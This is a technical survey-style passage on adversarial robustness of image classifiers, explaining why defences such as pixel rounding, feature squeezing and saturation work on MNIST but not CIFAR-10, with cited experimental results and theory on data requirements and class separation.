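Comparing robustness scores on the two datasets is not enough to determine whether a difference comes from the data, the networks or a weak attack, as clean logit pairing showed. Researchers need to tune an adaptive attack separately for each dataset and run it until more steps and restarts make no difference. If the protection then disappears on both, the original attack was too weak. If it remains on MNIST but disappears on CIFAR-10, the cause is the data or the networks researchers use with each dataset.

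Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is too weak to test a defence properly. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and a white-box attack should do better than a black-box one. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, and raising the limit should produce more successes. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. If the results for a defence on MNIST violate any of these expectations, they are weak evidence that the defence works there. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs don't catch every case, so meeting all the expectations doesn't prove that the attack was adequate.

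Researchers can also test a suspected property of the data directly. Carlini and Wagner believed that the PCA detector depended on MNIST's blank border. They correctly predicted that it would find nothing on CIFAR-10 and would miss MNIST attacks that avoided the late principal components. A reverse test would add a black border to CIFAR-10 images and attack them without trying to evade the detector. If this explanation is right, the detector should start to work.

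Differences between networks are harder to rule out. Bhagoji and colleagues defended an MNIST classifier by giving it only the first few principal components of each image. Fooling their fully connected network took nearly three times as much distortion with 25 components as with all 784. But Carlini and Wagner found that almost any undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool, and that the same reduction gave a convolutional network no benefit. If a defence works with a simple network on digits and fails with a deep one on photographs, the cause may therefore be the network rather than the images.

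By these standards, kernel density estimation shows the clearest dataset effect among the defences in this section. On MNIST, it raised the mean distortion by 86% even against an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, it failed against an attack that was not designed to evade it. The defence faced the stronger attack on MNIST, so a weak attack cannot explain its better result there. An even stronger attack on MNIST might reduce the 86%, but the detector would still fail on CIFAR-10.

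## Why are nearly black-and-white images easy to defend?

One of the simplest defences rounds every pixel to pure black or pure white before the image reaches the network. On MNIST, this leaves an L∞ attacker few ways to change the input image and barely affects clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it destroys too much of the picture to be useful. Kernel density estimation also worked better on MNIST, but the evidence for rounding is stronger because researchers have proved that it protects most MNIST digits when the attacker's budget is small.

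### Rounding a pixel undoes a small change

On MNIST, an attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.3. This can raise a nearly black pixel from 0.02 to at most 0.32, and lower a nearly white one from 0.97 to no lower than 0.67. Rounding at 0.5 turns these into 0 and 1, as it would have without the attack, so the attack has no effect. But a grey pixel at 0.45, which normally rounds to 0, will round to 1 if the attacker adds just over 0.05. Rounding then makes the damage worse, because it turns a change of about 0.05 into a change of 1.

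An attacker with a budget of ε can normally change every pixel, but after rounding he can flip only those within ε of the cutoff, which on MNIST means pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. That 6% is about 47 of the 784 pixels, probably most of them on the smoothed edges of the pen strokes.

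An attacker who can flip 47 pixels independently can still produce 2⁴⁷ different rounded images, or about 140 trillion. Rounding therefore doesn't guarantee a correct classification, so its value has to be measured.

### How much protection does rounding give on MNIST?

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that a network with rounded inputs, not trained on attacked images, misclassified at most 11.4% of digits under a repeated version of FGSM with a budget of 0.3. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used a more thorough attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starting points, and counted an image as broken if any of the 20 attempts succeeded.

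| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.2% | 0% | not given |
| Ordinary training, rounded inputs | 98.9% | 74.6% | 64.1% |
| Adversarial training, rounded inputs | 99.3% | 91% | 87.1% |

Rounding alone raised robust accuracy from 0% to 74.6% and lowered clean accuracy by about a quarter of a point. The network with rounded inputs also trained faster. It reached 80% robust accuracy (against a weaker attack with no restarts) after 2.9 minutes, while adversarial training without rounding took 96 minutes.

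All of these scores are upper bounds. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) provided a lower bound in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. For each image, they found which pixels the attacker could flip, listed every rounded image those flips could produce, and ran the network on all of them. If the network labels every one correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image.

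For a network that combined rounding with adversarial training, this method certified 96.4% of the MNIST test images at a budget of 0.1. The best earlier figure was 94.2%, from a much more complicated method. The certified share fell to 25.0% at 0.2 and 4.3% at 0.3, mainly because the lists became too long to check. At 0.3, Chen and colleagues gave up on the other 95.7% of images, each of which had more than 2²⁵ possible rounded versions. The protection is proved for small budgets, but at the usual MNIST budget the evidence still comes from failed attacks.

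### Why rounding fails on photographs

A digit can be recognised mostly from where the ink is, and rounding preserves that. A photograph also depends on shading, texture and colour. Rounding each of the three colour values in a CIFAR-10 pixel to 0 or 1 leaves only 8 of the original 16.8 million colours. Chen and colleagues found that this lowered an ordinary network's clean accuracy from 95.0% to 38.3%. Retraining the network on rounded images raised it only to 80.4%.

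A defender can keep more of the picture by rounding to more levels, but this also gives the attacker more cutoffs to push pixels across. With k evenly spaced levels there are k − 1 cutoffs, and a value is vulnerable if it lies within ε of any of them. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the vulnerable share would be

(k − 1) · 2ε, up to a maximum of 1.

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the attacker can flip 6% of values with two levels, 44% with eight and 94% with sixteen. The two-level share is about as small as on MNIST, but using so few levels badly damages the picture. The picture looks almost normal with sixteen levels, but the attacker can then flip nearly every value.

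Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the technique that had defeated thermometer encoding. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 networks retrained on rounded images. They attacked the ordinary networks with a quarter of the usual budget.

| Levels per colour | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | Ordinary training: robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
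|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 46.4% | 78.4% | 38.3% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 28.1% | 87.2% | 46.9% |
| 16 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 87.7% | 47.2% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.0% | 4.2% | 87.3% | 45.5% |

In the ordinary networks, each improvement in clean accuracy came with a drop in robust accuracy. Rounding pixel values to eight or sixteen levels improved the adversarially trained networks by less than two points, and rounding to two levels made them worse.

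Evenly spaced levels might be a poor choice for photographs, so Chen and colleagues also chose colour palettes to suit each dataset. One method repeatedly picked the most common remaining colour and discarded similar ones. With 300 colours, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached at most 47.1%, however they chose the palette.

Chen and colleagues explain rounding's failure on CIFAR-10 by how pixel values cluster. Rounding works if the values form a few tight groups that are far apart, because a small change can't move a pixel from one group to another. They proved this for idealised images in which each pixel is one of a few true colours plus a little noise. If a defender can estimate each true colour to within ν, and the colours are more than 16ν apart, rounding reduces any attack of size up to 5ν to an error of at most ν. MNIST has two such groups, near black and near white.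 When Chen and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 colours, they saw no clear groups.

Rounding pixels to two levels does not work well on every set of small greyscale images. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing, but they contain many shades. An ordinary network retrained on images rounded to two levels had 80.9% robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, it had 41.4% at a budget of only 0.1, and its clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 86.4%.

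### Feature squeezing

Rounding can also help detect an attack. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) ran a classifier on an image and on a simplified ("squeezed") copy, then compared the two sets of class probabilities. The score is the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the network is certain of a different class each time. Squeezing a clean image should have little effect on the predictions, while squeezing an adversarial example should undo the attack and change the answer.

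Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used to choose it would trigger an alarm. When they rounded each colour value to one bit, the threshold was 0.0005 on MNIST and 1.9997 on CIFAR-10. Rounding barely changed the predictions for almost all clean digits, but it changed the predictions for some clean photographs as much as an attack could. The one-bit detector caught 90.3% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 1.3% on CIFAR-10.

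Other kinds of squeezing suit photographs better. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, and a detector based on one caught 83.6% of the CIFAR-10 attacks. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, so the detection rates are better evidence of how rounding affects each kind of image than of security.

### Adversarial training can produce the same thresholds

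Mądry and colleagues found that adversarially trained MNIST networks had come to use something close to rounding. They inspected two such networks, trained from different random starting weights. The first layer of each had 32 filters, which would normally combine neighbouring pixels to pick out features such as edges. Only three of the filters did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. The filter therefore looked at one pixel at a time and computed

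ReLU(αx − β),

where x is the pixel value, α and β are constants, and ReLU replaces any negative number with 0. The output stays at exactly 0 until αx exceeds β, so small changes to a dark pixel disappear. The rest of the network received three copies of the digit, each with a different threshold.

The networks learned these filters during training. Mądry and colleagues then tried to build the filters and other features of the trained networks in by hand, hoping to do without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Thresholds in the first layer therefore help the trained networks resist attack, but copying them did not reproduce the robustness.

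The learned thresholds also depend on the budget used in training. Tramèr and Boneh (*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, 2019) trained a network of the same design and found filters with a threshold at the training budget, so a black pixel raised by the full budget still gives 0. This may explain what happened when Eykholt and colleagues raised the attacker's budget from 0.3 to 0.35. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 89.7% to 34.9%, while that of an ordinary network with rounded inputs fell only from 74.6% to 64.1%. A change of 0.35 can push a black pixel past a learned threshold of 0.3, but not past the rounding cutoff of 0.5.

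### Large changes to a few pixels

Rounding works only if the attacker must keep the change to each pixel small. If he can turn a black pixel white, rounding leaves it white. Xu and colleagues tested one-bit rounding on MNIST against different versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, all of which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. With rounding, accuracy rose to 100% under the L∞ version but stayed at 0% under the L0 version, which altered only about 5% of the pixels but changed some of them by almost the full range from black to white.

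He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked rounding under the L2 norm, which limits the total size of the change but not the change to any one pixel. After each step, their attack checked whether the rounded version of the image fooled the network, and they restarted it from several random points. It succeeded on every MNIST digit they tried, though rounding raised the mean distortion from 1.38 to 3.86. It also succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried with rounding to eight levels, which raised the mean distortion from 0.214 to 0.945. He and colleagues judged even the larger change to the photographs imperceptible.

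Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their own MNIST network, protected by a detector that combined one-bit rounding with a median filter. The attack succeeded on 68% of images, but on only 1% when they limited each pixel's change to 0.3. They applied the limit by trimming changes the attack had already made. An attack designed to stay within the limit might do better, so the 1% is weak evidence of robustness.

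A network that relies on thresholds can also seem more robust than it is when tested with gradient-based attacks. Suppose a filter outputs 0 for every pixel value up to 0.3. An L2 attacker can change the filter's output by raising a black pixel to 0.5, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so it doesn't indicate that this would help. Tramèr and Boneh found that their L∞-trained MNIST network had high accuracy under L2 attacks that follow the gradient. Attacks that use only the network's final decisions broke it, and overall accuracy within an L2 budget of 2 was 11.3%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same pattern in networks trained against several norms at once. Those with more threshold filters tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that need no gradient.

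An attacker limited to small pixel changes can do more damage by also rotating the digit. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rotating each digit by 20 degrees before an L∞ attack reduced the accuracy of both the rounding network and Mądry and colleagues' network to 65%. The rotation alone caused less than 5% error. Also flipping five random pixels in each image reduced accuracy to below 50%.

### How many training images does robustness need?

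The datasets may also differ in how many training images a network needs to become robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied this with two artificial datasets simple enough for exact proofs. Each example x is a list of d numbers with a label y, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a classifier f, they define

standard error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ],

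robust error = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ].

Robust error is therefore 1 minus robust accuracy.

In the Gaussian model, each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, and each point's entries vary continuously, more like the shades in a photograph. The centres are θ* and −θ*, where θ* is an unknown list of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. An example x is yθ*, where the label y is 1 or −1, plus random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise in any one entry can be much larger than the signal, but the signal adds up over all d entries.

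Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single training example is enough to learn a classifier that, with high probability, has a standard error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example x by its label y to get the weights w = yx, then labels a new input x′ by the sign of the weighted sum Σ wᵢx′ᵢ.

It is easy to attack because most of w is noise. The useful part of the weighted sum is about d, ignoring constants. An attacker who moves every entry by ε in the harmful direction changes the sum by ε times the total size of the weights, or about ε · d · d^(1/4). This exceeds d once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4), which is a very small change when d is large. Averaging n training examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The attacker's effect then drops below d once

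n > ε²√d, again ignoring constants.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times this number of examples is enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for budgets up to 1/4. They also proved that no learning method can succeed with far fewer examples. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d, any method has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, almost as bad as always giving the same answer.

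The proof of this limit uses the learner's uncertainty about θ*. From a few noisy examples, the best estimate of each entry is close to zero. If every entry of the estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from examples of one class and add it to examples of the other. The learner's training data then gives it no way to distinguish the two classes. The attacker needs only one fixed change per class, and it works against every learning method.

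Schmidt and colleagues based the Bernoulli model on MNIST's black and white pixels. Every entry of θ* and x is either −1 or +1. Each entry of x matches the corresponding entry of yθ* with probability 1/2 + τ and is flipped otherwise, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for a standard error of at most 1%. A linear classifier still needs many more examples to be robust. At the largest budgets it can withstand, it needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. It can't be robust for budgets above 3τ.

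Thresholding removes this extra requirement. Before classifying, the learner replaces each entry with +1 if it is at least 0 and with −1 otherwise. If ε is below 1, no permitted change can move an entry across 0, so thresholding restores the original example exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1%. These entries run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 1 corresponds to 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is the distance from pure black to the threshold.

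Two datasets can therefore be equally easy to classify but need very different amounts of data for robustness. The theorems don't prove that CIFAR-10 resembles the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may contain less noise than that model, and that a learning method could do better if it started with correct assumptions about those images.

### Experiments with smaller training sets

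Schmidt and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real images. They trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers) and tested them with 20-step PGD at several budgets. For each subset size and budget, they reported the best result from any network. On all three datasets, the networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

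On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all of its attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, which is another sign of too little data. On MNIST, a similarly trained network classified about 90% of attacked test images correctly, close to its training accuracy.

To test thresholding, the researchers replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). Subtracting the second output from the first gives 0 for every pixel below ε and 1 − 2ε for every pixel above 1 − ε, so later layers can remove any permitted change to a pixel that started at exactly 0 or 1. With these filters, networks needed significantly fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, the filters gave nearly the best robustness then known, even without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues'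 hand-built thresholds had failed completely. The larger budget usually used for MNIST, 0.3, may explain some of the difference.

The same kind of filter made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. That fits the theory, but photographs differ from digits in many other ways. To isolate the effect of pixel values, researchers have to change those values without changing the images' content, as Ding and colleagues did a year later.

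## Which property of a dataset decides how robust a model can be?

CIFAR-10 photographs have more pixels than MNIST digits, three colour channels instead of one, and subjects that vary far more in appearance. To find out which difference matters for robustness, researchers have either changed one property while keeping the others fixed, or measured a property of both datasets and checked whether it predicts robust accuracy.

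The evidence is strongest for pixel values. When researchers push CIFAR-10's pixel values towards their extremes, adversarially trained networks classify attacked images almost as well as clean ones. But nobody has found a single number that predicts robustness on both datasets, and some candidates wrongly predict that CIFAR-10 is easier to defend. All the attacks in this section change the input image, not the stored weights.

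### Changing the pixel values but keeping the pictures

Ding and colleagues made altered versions of each dataset that people would still label the same way, then trained and attacked new networks on each version. They smoothed MNIST to make it less black and white. Each pixel kept its own value or took the average of the pixels around it, whichever was brighter, so the strokes gained grey edges.

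Ordinary networks had a clean accuracy of at least 98.5% on every version. Adversarially trained networks, attacked with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3, had a robust accuracy of 98.1% on digits rounded to pure black and white and 95.1% on the original digits. (Mądry and colleagues' 89.3% came from a stronger attack.) Robust accuracy fell to 89.6% when the averaging window was five pixels wide and to 83.1% when it was eight.

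For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues did the opposite and pushed each colour value x away from the middle of its range, using

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

A saturation level of p = 2 leaves the image unchanged, lower levels pull pixel values towards the middle, and an infinite level rounds every value to 0 or 1. The table shows the results at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Saturation level | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
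|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

In their discussion, Ding and colleagues give slightly different figures for level 16: robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. The objects, labels and training method were unchanged. On either set of figures, almost every image that the network classified correctly before the attack at level 16 was still classified correctly under it.

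The formula may explain why the scores level off. The two pixel values nearest the middle, 127/255 and 128/255, move to about 0.25 and 0.75 at level 16. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can't push any of them across the middle, so a network could undo the attack by rounding. The adversarially trained networks may be doing something similar. At level 16 their clean accuracy is about the same as on fully rounded images, although an ordinary network can use the remaining shades to reach 92.9%.

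The same pattern appears in certified robustness. On black-and-white MNIST, Ding and colleagues trained a network with 97.65% clean accuracy and a certified error under attack of at most 3.00%. On the original MNIST, the same method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.70%, and on CIFAR-10 the bound was higher still. Some of this difference may come from the proof method, because certified bounds often overstate the true error.

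### Harder to classify, easier to defend

A dataset can be difficult in one way but not the other. Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST, turning its shaded pictures of clothing into white outlines on black. They then trained and attacked networks on both versions in the same way as on MNIST.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
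|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST edges | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information, so ordinary networks classify them less accurately. But adversarial training hardly lowers accuracy on them, and the attack then lowers it very little. Replacing MNIST with a harder set of black-and-white symbols would therefore keep the property that makes MNIST easy to defend.

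Smaller changes to a dataset can also affect robustness. Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, as photo software does to correct exposure. The clean accuracy of ordinary networks hardly changed, but adversarially trained networks varied widely in both clean and robust accuracy. The same defence could therefore score differently on two collections of photographs just because the cameras had different settings.

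There is a mathematical reason why clean accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. If a transformation is one-to-one, it loses no information, so the best possible classifier is exactly as accurate afterwards as before. The distance an attacker must move an image to change its class, however, can be completely different. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary images whose d pixel values are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose first that the label depends only on whether the first pixel is above one half. A perfect classifier exists, and an attacker can fool it on a share 2ε of the images. Suppose instead that the label depends on whether the sum of all the pixels is above d/2. A perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker now succeeds on at least

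1 − 1/(4dε²)

of the images. With 3,072 values per image and a budget of 8/255, the attacker succeeds on about 6% of images in the first case and at least 91% in the second.

### Why saturation is not a defence

Ding and colleagues treated the saturated images as a new dataset, and their attacker changed each image after the saturation. A real attacker would change the original photograph, and the defender would then saturate the attacker's changes too. These results therefore don't show that a defender could protect a photograph by saturating it before classification.

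A calculation that Ding and colleagues do not make shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker raises a mid-grey value of 0.5 by 8/255, or 0.031. At level 16, their formula leaves 0.5 unchanged but turns 0.531 into about 0.85. The change is now about 0.35, or 11 times the budget the network was trained to resist.

Chen and colleagues' rounding experiments on CIFAR-10 can be compared directly with Ding and colleagues' experiment, because an infinite saturation level is the same as rounding to two levels. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 78.4%, close to Ding and colleagues' 80.0%, but its robust accuracy was 38.3% instead of 79.7%. Chen and colleagues let the attacker act before the rounding rather than after it. The networks may have differed in other ways, but this is the obvious explanation for the 41-point gap.

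### Two explanations that did not work

Ding and colleagues tested two possible reasons why extreme pixel values help. The first was that they leave the attacker less room to change the image. A mid-grey pixel can move by ε in either direction, while a black pixel can only get brighter, so its range is half as wide. These halvings multiply across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the volume of permitted changes around a fully saturated image is about 2²⁹⁸⁸ times smaller than around an original one.

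One experiment let the attacker make pixels darker than black or brighter than white, which gives every image the same room for perturbation. Robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated CIFAR-10 and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images. The largest drop was on black-and-white MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. The extra room barely helped the attacker, so lack of room can't explain the difference in robustness.

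The other explanation was the distance between classes. Saturation moves images further apart, so a boundary between two classes could lie further from both. For each image, Ding and colleagues averaged the L2 distance to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes. They then averaged the smallest tenth of these values in each class. Across the altered datasets, robust accuracy was generally higher when this distance was larger.

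They removed this link by shrinking every pixel value in some digits towards 0.5, which lowers the contrast and brings the classes closer together without adding new shades. They adjusted the contrast until three versions of MNIST had the same distance between classes, 6.85. Robust accuracy still differed, at 89.6% on smoothed digits, 94.9% on the original digits and 98.5% on black-and-white digits, so distance between classes is not enough to predict robustness.

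The black-and-white result fits an explanation based on single pixels. Reducing the contrast changed black to 0.105 and white to 0.895. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 couldn't move either value past 0.5, so rounding would still undo the attack.

Robustness depends on the number of training images as well as on pixel values. When Ding and colleagues varied that number, robust accuracy on MNIST stopped improving at about 27,000 images, while on CIFAR-10 it was still rising with the full training set. Black-and-white MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10 also differed in how much data they needed, although both contain only extreme pixel values. A larger network didn't make up for the shortage of data. On the original CIFAR-10, making the layers four times as wide raised robust accuracy on the training images from 50.4% to 90.3% but lowered it on the test images from 45.5% to 43.2%.

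### The images or the task?

Networks may also be more robust when recognising digits than when recognising animals, whatever the pixel values. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) tried to separate the effect of the task from that of the images by averaging each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. They trained some networks to name the digit in these blended images and others to name the object. For comparison, they enlarged the MNIST digits to the size of CIFAR-10 images and trained the same types of network on each original dataset.

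They attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3 and calculated

R = (1 / (0.3 · f(0))) ∫ f(ε) dε, over ε from 0 to 0.3,

where f(ε) is accuracy at budget ε. Dividing by the clean accuracy f(0) keeps a network from scoring well only because it started from a higher accuracy. A score of 1 means that the attack had no effect. The table gives the average of 20 fully trained networks of each type.

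| Network | MNIST | Blended images, digit task | CIFAR-10 | Blended images, object task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fully connected | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On the same blended images, models were several times more robust when classifying digits than when classifying objects. But they were only about half as robust at classifying digits in the blended images as in plain MNIST. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that both the task and the images affect robustness.

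The separation is imperfect, however. Blending halves the digit's contrast, so a change of 0.1 is twice as large relative to that contrast, which could explain part of the drop from plain MNIST. The digit also still has nearly two-valued pixels, while the photograph keeps its fine shades, so the two tasks still depend on different kinds of pixel information. FGSM is a weak attack, none of the networks had a defence, and most of the perturbation budgets were far above the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what makes undefended networks fragile than about whether a defence will transfer.

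Kunhardt and colleagues also fine-tuned networks trained on MNIST on CIFAR-10 to see whether their robustness would survive, and almost none of it did. Compared with training on CIFAR-10 alone, the final score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.097 to 0.109 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, but fell from 0.034 to 0.032 for the fully connected network and from 0.139 to 0.115 for ResNet50.

### How far apart are the classes?

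If two images from different classes are very close together, no classifier can be robust on both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked for such pairs by measuring the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker with a budget of ε can make two images identical only if they are within 2ε of each other. That distance is 0.6 for MNIST, at the usual budget of 0.3, and about 0.063 for CIFAR-10. In both datasets, the closest images from different classes are farther apart than this. Their separation is almost seven times the budget on CIFAR-10 and about two and a half times on MNIST, so by this measure CIFAR-10 should be easier to defend.

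Yang and colleagues proved that this kind of separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class nearest to the input. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the answer doesn't change.

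The proof assumes that the classifier can be built from every image that could belong to each class, but a real network has only its training set. Like Schmidt and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found a large gap in accuracy on CIFAR-10 between attacked training images (about 93%) and attacked test images (43.5%). On MNIST, at the smaller budget of 0.1, the gap was under three points. TRADES, another robust training method, reached 48.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised this to 52.3%, still far below the 100% that the theorem allows.

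A theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that such a gap can be impossible to close. It describes a family of artificial datasets, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A learner can easily reach 100% clean accuracy on any of them, because the sign of one input always gives the label. But that input is easy to attack, and the training examples don't reveal the robust rule. Every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family. So separation between classes means that a robust classifier exists, but a network may still be unable to learn one.

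### Pairing up images that an attacker can merge

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses the distances between images to calculate a limit on accuracy under attack. If two images from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where any classifier must be wrong about at least one. The method finds the largest number of such pairs that share no image. If there are 2,000 images in each class and 500 pairs, every classifier must misclassify at least 500 of the 4,000 images under attack, an error of 12.5%. Matching the images is a simple case of optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

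They applied this to classes 3 and 7 of each dataset, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Under the L∞ norm, the classes were so well separated that the limit was of little interest. Under the L2 norm, an attacker needed a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

Actual training gave the opposite order. Adversarial training stopped working once the L2 budget passed 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on MNIST. The method's limit may partly reflect image size, because L2 distances tend to grow with the number of values, and a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many as an MNIST image. The method can still prove that a budget is too large for any defence.

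*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the limits from counting errors to losses such as cross-entropy, which networks commonly minimise during training. These are still limits on what the best possible classifier can achieve, and a trained network can do much worse.

### How quickly do errors spread?

A classifier's existing mistakes also limit its robustness, because an attacker can succeed on any image within ε of a point that the classifier gets wrong. In some high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any region of reasonable size, a property called concentration of measure. In such a distribution, even a 1% error rate makes nearly every image vulnerable.

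Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how strongly this applies to real images. If E is the region where a classifier makes mistakes and E_ε is everything within ε of it, the lowest possible error under attack is

h(α, ε) = min P(E_ε), over all regions E with P(E) ≥ α,

where α is the error rate without an attack. To find a good region under the L∞ norm, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and placed all the mistakes outside the boxes. The table compares their estimates with the best published results they cite for trained networks.

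| Dataset and budget | Estimated lowest error under attack | Trained network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞, 0.3 | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, L2, 1.5 | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 29.2% | 53.0% |

Under the L∞ norm, this measure at least puts the datasets in the right order. It also suggests that the MNIST network was close to its limit, while the CIFAR-10 network's error rate was 24 points above its own. But the estimated limit for CIFAR-10 is higher partly because it assumes a clean error of about 13%, to match the trained network. Assuming about 5% lowered the estimate to 18.1%. Under the L2 norm, the gap was large on MNIST too, so networks trained on MNIST are not always close to the limit.

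The estimates are not strict limits either, because Mahloujifar and colleagues searched only some of the possible regions and a better one might exist. Ding and colleagues' network misclassified only 4.9% of attacked MNIST digits, less than the estimated minimum of 8.3%, although a stronger attack might have fooled it more often. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also objects that the calculation does not use the labels, so it allows the mistakes to fall wherever they do least harm, which makes the limit unrealistically favourable to the defender.

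In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived a limit on robustness by assuming that a smooth generator produces the images from a list of random numbers. If the list is long and small changes to its numbers change the image only slightly, most images can be pushed into another class by a small change. They calculated that for a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, an attacker never needs a change larger than 10% of the image's length (its norm). An adversarially trained network failed at about 0.2%. They gave no figure for MNIST, but the limit for photographs of house numbers was 36%, which would make those easier to defend than CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the networks were so far below the limit that something else must account for most of their weakness.

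### Intrinsic dimension

A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe how its images vary. Pictures of one rigid object turning on a fixed axis would have an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many pixels they contained. In theory, the number of examples needed to learn a boundary between classes can grow exponentially with intrinsic dimension. That would fit the evidence that robust training on CIFAR-10 lacks enough data.

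Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is

m = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, summed over j from 1 to k − 1.

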